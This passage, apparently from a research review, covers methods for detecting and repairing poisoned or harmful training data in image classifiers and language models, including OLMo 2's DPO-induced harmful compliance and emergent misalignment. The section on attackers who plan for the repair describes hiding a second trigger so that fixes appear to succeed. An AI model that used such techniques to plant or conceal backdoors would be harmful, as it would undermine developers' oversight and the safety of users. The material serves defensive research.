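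Finding a random sample of the poisoned documents isn't feasible for a large language model. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were the same length, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. Reviewers who read a million chosen at random would find one or two of the 250 poisoned ones. In practice, developers would depend on detectors, complaints and tip-offs, none of which produces a random sample.

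The harm from a biased sample depends on how much the corrupted examples vary. When every poisoned image has the same white corner, almost any of them is enough, which is why Potion could often repair a model from one. Schoepf and colleagues also tried a trigger that appeared in a randomly chosen corner of each image. Giving Potion one known image then had no effect, but with random samples of at least 10%, it healed 98%. The smallest of those samples had ten images, and ten random images include all four corners about 78% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a tip-off led developers only to images with the trigger in the bottom-right corner.

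Mozafari and colleagues came closer to testing a wrong guess. They applied CUTS to a model trained on Clothing1M, whose real labelling errors follow an unknown pattern. To imitate those errors, they gave 1,000 images random labels. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, from 66.4% to 69.3%. The inaccurate imitation therefore helped here, but fine-tuning on images with correct labels raised accuracy by almost twice as much, 5.2 points.

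The known examples may also include clean ones, a complication that Goel and colleagues left for later work. In Li and colleagues' test with a patch on CIFAR-10 images, fewer than one in five of the flagged images were poisoned. Potion's stopping rule would fail badly on such a list. Potion shrinks weights until accuracy on the flagged images falls below 20% of its starting value, but a perfect repair would leave that accuracy above 70%, because most of the images are clean and correctly labelled. Potion could reach its threshold only by ruining the model. REM uses a similar rule in its second step, although it trains the model again afterwards. Developers should therefore have people check the flagged examples before using either method.

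### Attackers who plan for the repair

An attacker who expects developers to find some of the poison can try to make that part misleading. Suppose the attacker labels 500 images "airplane", 250 with a white corner and 250 with a faint pattern that is much harder to notice, and developers find only the white-corner images. Potion would measure which weights matter to those images and shrink those weights until the white corner no longer worked, without checking for a second trigger. REM would train its shared units on the white-corner images, but the images with the faint pattern would stay in the training data, and the original units could learn that trigger again. CUTS would imitate only the white-corner trigger.

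Developers can measure corrected accuracy and attack success rate only on inputs with a known trigger, so every measurement they can make would show a successful repair. Goel and colleagues say that good methods should withstand attackers who know how the repair works, but their own tests and the main tests of Potion, REM and CUTS used attacks that were not designed to counter the repair.

A repair can still help developers find more of the corruption. Goel and colleagues found that, after SSD, the model classified most of the poisoned training images correctly. Developers could inspect the images in the retain set whose labels differ from the repaired model's predictions. In the example above, they would find any images with white corners that they had missed, and retraining without any of the white-corner images would avoid SSD's loss of accuracy. They would not find the images with the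 faint pattern this way, because the repaired model would still predict the attacker's labels for them.

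## Does this work on large language models?

Researchers have tested most removal methods on image classifiers, where one misclassified picture can reveal a fault. A large language model's faults usually appear in some answers and not in others. For example, a model might obey a dangerous request once in 13 attempts. To measure such a fault, researchers sample many answers and usually have a second language model judge each one, so the judge's mistakes also affect the result.

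Developers train large language models in several stages, and bad data can enter at any of them. Pretraining on a huge collection of text teaches the model to predict the next token. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations. Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better.

Attribution also takes more computation and is less reliable on large language models. It takes more computation because each training example's gradient has an entry for every weight that training adjusts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traced harmful answers in a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. Influence functions ran out of memory, and LESS, which compresses the gradients, took 140 hours. The paper also reports that short answers tend to have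 larger gradients than long ones, so a score that depends on the gradient's size can favour short examples whatever they contain.

### Filtering the data or editing the model

Training in stages gives developers an option between editing the finished model and retraining from scratch. If the bad examples appear only in the last stage and developers have kept a copy of the model from before it, they can filter that stage's data and repeat only that stage. This removes the bad examples' influence exactly, because the earlier stages never used them. The slices in SISA work the same way.

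Developers have to edit the finished model if they lack the earlier copy or the data, or if repeating the stage would take too much computation. They usually have to edit it for a fault from pretraining too, since repeating that stage means repeating nearly all the computation. Most of the studies below instead filter the data and repeat fine-tuning or preference training, so they test how well attribution finds the examples that matter but provide little evidence about editing methods such as SCRUB or Potion.

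### A fault in OLMo 2 that nobody planted

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) audited OLMo 2, a family of language models from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI publishes its training data and intermediate copies of its models, so outsiders such as Xiao and Aranguri can repeat a training stage. The last stage they studied was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. AllenAI used 378,341 pairs, with answers drawn from 20 language models and graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random other answer became the rejected one.

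The audit began without a known fault. Xiao and Aranguri compared the model before and after DPO on prompts from real users. Let r₀ be the earlier model's answer to prompt p and r₁ the later model's answer. They fed both answers to the earlier model and averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. Writing a(p, r) for this average, the change in behaviour is

v_behaviour = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

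Each training pair has a vector of the same kind:

v_pair = a(p, accepted answer) − a(p, rejected answer)

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (v_behaviour · v_pair) / (length of v_behaviour × length of v_pair)

A score near 1 suggests that the pair pushed the model towards the new behaviour, and a negative score suggests that it pushed the model away from it. Xiao and Aranguri computed the scores for random samples of prompts and pairs, then clustered the prompts and pairs that had similar patterns of scores.

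They read each group to find out what its examples had in common. One group concerned formatting, with the model using about six times as many bold markers per answer after DPO. In another, the model had learned to give longer replies to greetings such as "hello". A third contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO and now complied with. In the training pairs linked to this group, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused. Some of these requests were mild, such as one for an insult in medieval English.

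Further tests showed that the model refused a harmful request on its own but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. The rate was close to zero before DPO, and it stayed low after DPO if the prompt had no formatting instruction. The 32-billion-parameter model complied 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with a human reviewer on 90.6% of a sample of 500. The formatting instruction works much like a backdoor trigger, but no attacker chose it, and ordinary users write such instructions all the time.

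To trace the fault, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts. They kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the model after DPO, and only when the formatting instruction was included. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors at one layer to get the probe. As a check, they added a multiple of the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations. That model's rate of harmful answers to prompts with a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%, so the probe's direction affects this behaviour.

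They then ranked all the training pairs by similarity to the probe. They either removed the highest-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the refusal became the accepted answer. Then they repeated DPO. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs at random, by gradients (LESS), and by how much more toxic a language model judged the accepted answer than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after each repair, compared with 7.63% before.

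| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the probe cut harmful answers by 63%, and switching their labels instead cut them by 78%. The probe's lead depends on how many pairs are removed. With 3,000 removed, both the gradients and the toxicity judge did better. Removing 12,000 pairs by gradient brought the rate of harmful answers to 3.10%, almost as low as removing 30,000 with the probe. Results from the random removals also differ from one another by 1.5 points. Xiao and Aranguri's error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not chance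 in training, so gaps of about a point between methods mean little.

The 78% figure needs a further correction because switching 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate by 35%, to 4.96%, although most of those pairs presumably had nothing to do with the fault. One likely reason is that DPO produced the fault, and wrong preferences weaken DPO as a whole.

The side effects partly fit this explanation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.8% before DPO to 72.5% after it, but only to 68.2% after switching with the probe and 68.5% after random switching. The model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous before DPO, 6.8% after it, and 11.2% after switching. Switching did not reduce its ability to follow instructions, however. Removing the 30,000 pairs did less damage. GSM8K accuracy was 72.9%, and wrong refusals rose to 9.2%, about as much as after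 random removal.

Preference data is easy to correct because each pair has only two possible labels, so developers who know that a label is wrong also know the right one. But switching the label of a correct pair creates a new error. The similarity scores form a single bell curve around zero, with no separate cluster of bad pairs, so a list of 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, probably includes many harmless ones.

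The largest improvement came from removing whole sources. Xiao and Aranguri counted how many of each source model's accepted answers were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing an answer from the four most over-represented models. When they ranked pairs by the closest of the 150 behaviour vectors instead of the vectors' average, this cut the rate of harmful answers by 85%, to 1.17%, without hurting mathematics scores.

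This repair discarded far more data. It removed the 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, in which the four models had supplied the accepted answer, as well as pairs in which they had supplied only the rejected answer. Even the most over-represented model, InternLM-2.5-20B, had only 1.44% of its accepted answers among the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.79% for all models, so the four were not clearly bad sources. Xiao and Aranguri did not compare this repair with removing the data from four randomly chosen models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

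Ranking the pairs with the probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the toxicity judge, not counting the cost of repeating DPO. The same clustering also revealed a fault in the later OLMo 3, where harmful answers to certain role-play prompts rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed this fault but did not repair it, so the evidence for repair comes from one fault in one 7-billion-parameter model.

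### Broad faults from narrow data

In OLMo 2, the bad training pairs resembled the fault they caused. The resemblance is weaker in emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others described in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on wrong medical or career advice can have the same effect. Searching the training data for text similar to the harmful answers would probably miss the cause.

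Ordinary influence scores have a related weakness, because they measure an example's effect on the exact words of one answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Influence functions connected it to training topics such as legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues instead measure an example's effect on a trait. They take a direction v in the model's activations that represents, for example, "evil", and define

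f(x) = v · a(x)

which is large when the activations a(x) for input x point along v. They then put the gradient of f into the influence formula in place of the gradient of the test loss. Apart from sign and scale, the score of training example z is

∇f(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Two shortcuts avoid gradients. The vector filter scores a training answer by how far its activations point along v. The projection difference subtracts the score of the answer the model would have given anyway, because training on an answer changes little if the model already gives similar ones.

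Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated the fine-tuning. A language model then rated the models' answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

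Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered the ratings on every dataset, and worked better than using ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC. Most of the effect came from a few examples. Training on all the code data gave an evil rating of about 1, while training only on the highest-ranked part gave ratings about ten times as high. The vector filter worked well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on faulty mathematics, where nothing in the text looks evil. The filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

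The ranking of the methods changed on real data, where the vector filter, which needs the least computation, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. This raised the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same ability score and an evil rating of 0.8. But even the higher evil rating was only 2.3 out of 100, and the equal ability scores suggest that most of the conversations added little to the measured ability.

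### How much bad data has to go?

A dataset with only bad examples is a harder test, because an attribution method can't succeed just by telling good from bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different random starts and data orders. The models answered 44 questions ten times each, and a Qwen model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned.

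Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Influence scores therefore help identify which examples affect the rate. WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, was much less useful, since removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

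Even the best removal achieved little, and that result matters more for repair. In another experiment, training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, made a model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. Developers who filter out most of the bad advice could therefore see almost no improvement. Souly and colleagues found something similar with backdoors, which a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough to plant. The choice of examples still mattered at this size. Training on one selected 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and training on another gave only 20%.

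Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples have more influence than others. The most influential ones tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but filtering by those qualities worked less well than filtering by influence. The influence scores also depend on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for wrong advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores from other models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores did.

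Paulo and colleagues calculated influence on the same questions they used to measure misalignment, which could make their reasoning circular. However, filtering worked just as well when they used only half of the questions to calculate influence.

### Finding planted examples and finding causes

Li and colleagues' method, representation gradient tracing, had much higher success rates, but on a different task. It describes each example by two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the user asked. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which indicates how those activations would have to change to produce that answer. The method joins the two lists and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined lists and that of the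 faulty answer.

Li and colleagues planted four faults in separate fine-tuning runs. They added 250 harmful answers to 4,750 ordinary examples, and put a backdoor into 250 of another 5,000. In two sets of 1,000, they included 100 factual errors, which gave silver the chemical symbol for sodium or replaced Canada with Korea. The table shows, for Llama-3-8B, what percentage of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted.

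| Planted fault | Random choice | Influence function | LESS | Representation gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5 | 22.5 | 45.3 | 100 |
| Backdoor | 5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 100 |
| Wrong symbol for silver | 10 | 41.1 | 21.2 | 98.0 |
| Korea for Canada | 10 | 33.1 | 25.5 | 88.2 |

The method was also faster than LESS, taking 26 minutes instead of 140 hours on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. It can score the individual tokens of a training example, and in one case it flagged an incorrect symbol for silver. Developers could then correct one word and keep the rest of the example.

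Li and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning without the examples they found, so their figures only measure detection. The planted examples also resembled one another and stood out from ordinary instructions, unlike the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, which filters failed to find. A method that ranks by similarity will do well on such examples whether or not it measures cause and effect.

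The method that best detects bad examples does not always repair the model best. Paulo and colleagues tested WildGuard and influence scores on a mix of bad advice and an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard gave a random bad example a higher score than a random good one 99.98% of the time, while influence scores did so only 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. Some bad examples do little harm, so a method can miss many of them and still lead to a good repair.

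Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for harmful effects in data that appears harmless. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful, non-programming answers from a model trained on the insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The connection between the code and the broader fault was therefore visible in the Mistral model's gradients but weak in the Qwen model's.

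They also made gradient scores fast enough to compute for a full fine-tuning dataset. Their method leaves out the Hessian, uses only the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It processed the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end processors. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to harmful requests.

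| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Without the 20% a language model judged least safe | Without the 20% selected by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The "up to 22%" reduction that Reddy and colleagues report is relative. In absolute terms, Qwen's rate fell by about 11 percentage points. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge usually stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. Most of the authors work for DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, and other groups have not yet confirmed the result.

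A judge that reads the text made almost no difference on Tulu 3, although the toxicity judge had worked fairly well on OLMo 2. The bad pairs in OLMo 2 contained visibly harmful answers, while the examples removed from Tulu 3 included simple arithmetic stories and math solutions with error messages from failed programs. Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the damage.

A single set of scores, from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, helped all three models. This can fit with the partial agreement between models that Paulo and colleagues found, because roughly correct scores are enough for removing a fifth of a large mixed dataset, while ranking thousands of similar pieces of bad advice requires much finer distinctions.

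### Editing a poisoned summariser

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) edit models after training. The models, which included BART and Llama-3-8B, had been fine-tuned to summarise news and scientific articles, using training data in which an attacker had altered some of the summaries. The attacks reversed the sentiment of the summaries, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced social stereotypes. None of the attacks used a trigger, so the poisoned models produced corrupted summaries of ordinary articles.

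The repair has three steps:

1. Estimate every training example's influence on 1,000 clean articles with DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, and keep the 20% of examples with the largest effect in either direction.
2. Check these examples for signs of each attack, such as a negative summary of a positive article, and flag any that fail a check.
3. Apply gradient ascent to the flagged examples for at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, test the model on 500 clean articles, and go back to the previous copy if its summaries have become more than 5% worse.

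Between 87% and 89% of the poisoned examples were in the top 20% by influence, so the first step misses 11% to 13% of them before the checks begin. Narrowing the list to 10% caught only 71% to 73%, while widening it to 50% tripled the false alarms. Thota and Nilizadeh report that 85% to 92% of the flagged examples were truly poisoned and that the repair removed the attacker's effect in 85.3% of cases on average. Scores for word overlap with reference summaries fell by less than 0.6%, and the repair used a quarter to a sixth of the resources needed for full retraining. Against attackers who tried to avoid detection, for instance by writing examples with only moderate influence, the recovery rate was 78% to 82%.

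These results are much better than those of gradient ascent on the "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 or the false facts in Llama 3. Stopping early limits the damage that ascent usually does. The task may also be easier, because the model had learned to write accurate summaries from the clean examples and only had to lose a tendency that contradicted them. A backdoor doesn't conflict with clean data in this way, because it depends on a trigger.

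The recovery rate, like the attack success rate, measures only whether the attacker's effect is gone, not whether the new summary is good. Thota and Nilizadeh partly address this by checking whether the models copy sentences from the article or rephrase it. Poisoning had made them copy instead of rephrase, and the repair reversed 94% to 96% of that change. Their account of the repair is less clear, because fifty steps with 16 examples each would use 800 gradients, but they say it takes about 50,000 updates.

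If developers have only a finished model and no training data, Thota and Nilizadeh offer a test but no repair. They make small changes to the first sentences of an article, such as swapping in synonyms, and measure how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary:

sensitivity = (omission rate after changes − omission rate before) / omission rate before

If a model normally omits the opening sentences 20% of the time and the changes raise this to 30%, its sensitivity is 0.5. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones. The test flags a model whose sensitivity is more than two standard deviations above the average for known clean models, so developers need such models for comparison.

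### When clean data strengthens the poison

All these repairs rely on the assumption that a smaller share of bad data does less harm. Clarke and colleagues found exceptions. In one, a model answered in German only after they added clean examples to the poisoned ones. The training answers were all lists of numbers, with no German. A second model had written the poisoned lists in response to prompts containing the name Michael, while under instructions to reply in German.

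In a further test, they kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The model never answered in German when all the examples were poisoned. When 30% were poisoned and the rest clean, it answered 58.7% of prompts with the name in German. Extra training did not explain the difference, since using 20 times as many poisoned examples as in the original experiment, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. A Gemma model from Google was an exception and learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples alone.

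The effect also appeared with more conventional data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give birds obsolete 19th-century names whenever the prompt contained "Michael". When they added examples with other users and modern names, the share of 19th-century-style answers to unrelated questions from Michael rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. They also trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, labelling digits from 0 to 4 as "7" if they had a white patch. The patch made the model misread other digits as "7" 9.8% of the time, which rose to 60.5% after they added correctly labelled digits without patches.

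Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is the sum of one weight for the task (listing numbers) and another for the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well, and training may give the task the larger weight. The model then does not answer in German in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which forces the task's weight to 0 and the trigger's weight to 1.

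Removing some of the poison from a mostly clean dataset should not make a backdoor stronger. The dataset already contains the contrast between clean and poisoned examples, and removal only reduces the number of poisoned ones. In the bird experiment with Gemma, fewer poisoned examples produced the old-fashioned style less often. It appeared in 77.3% of answers with 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000, and in 7.7% with 100 in a training set of the same size.

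The risk is greater when nearly all the data from one source is poisoned and developers replace part of it with clean examples of the same kind. The replacements could supply the contrast that the original data lacked, and so create a backdoor that the original data had failed to create. How developers correct the examples probably matters too. If they write a clean answer but leave the trigger in the prompt, the corrected example contradicts the backdoor. If they also delete the trigger, the result is the kind of clean example that strengthened the backdoor in these experiments.
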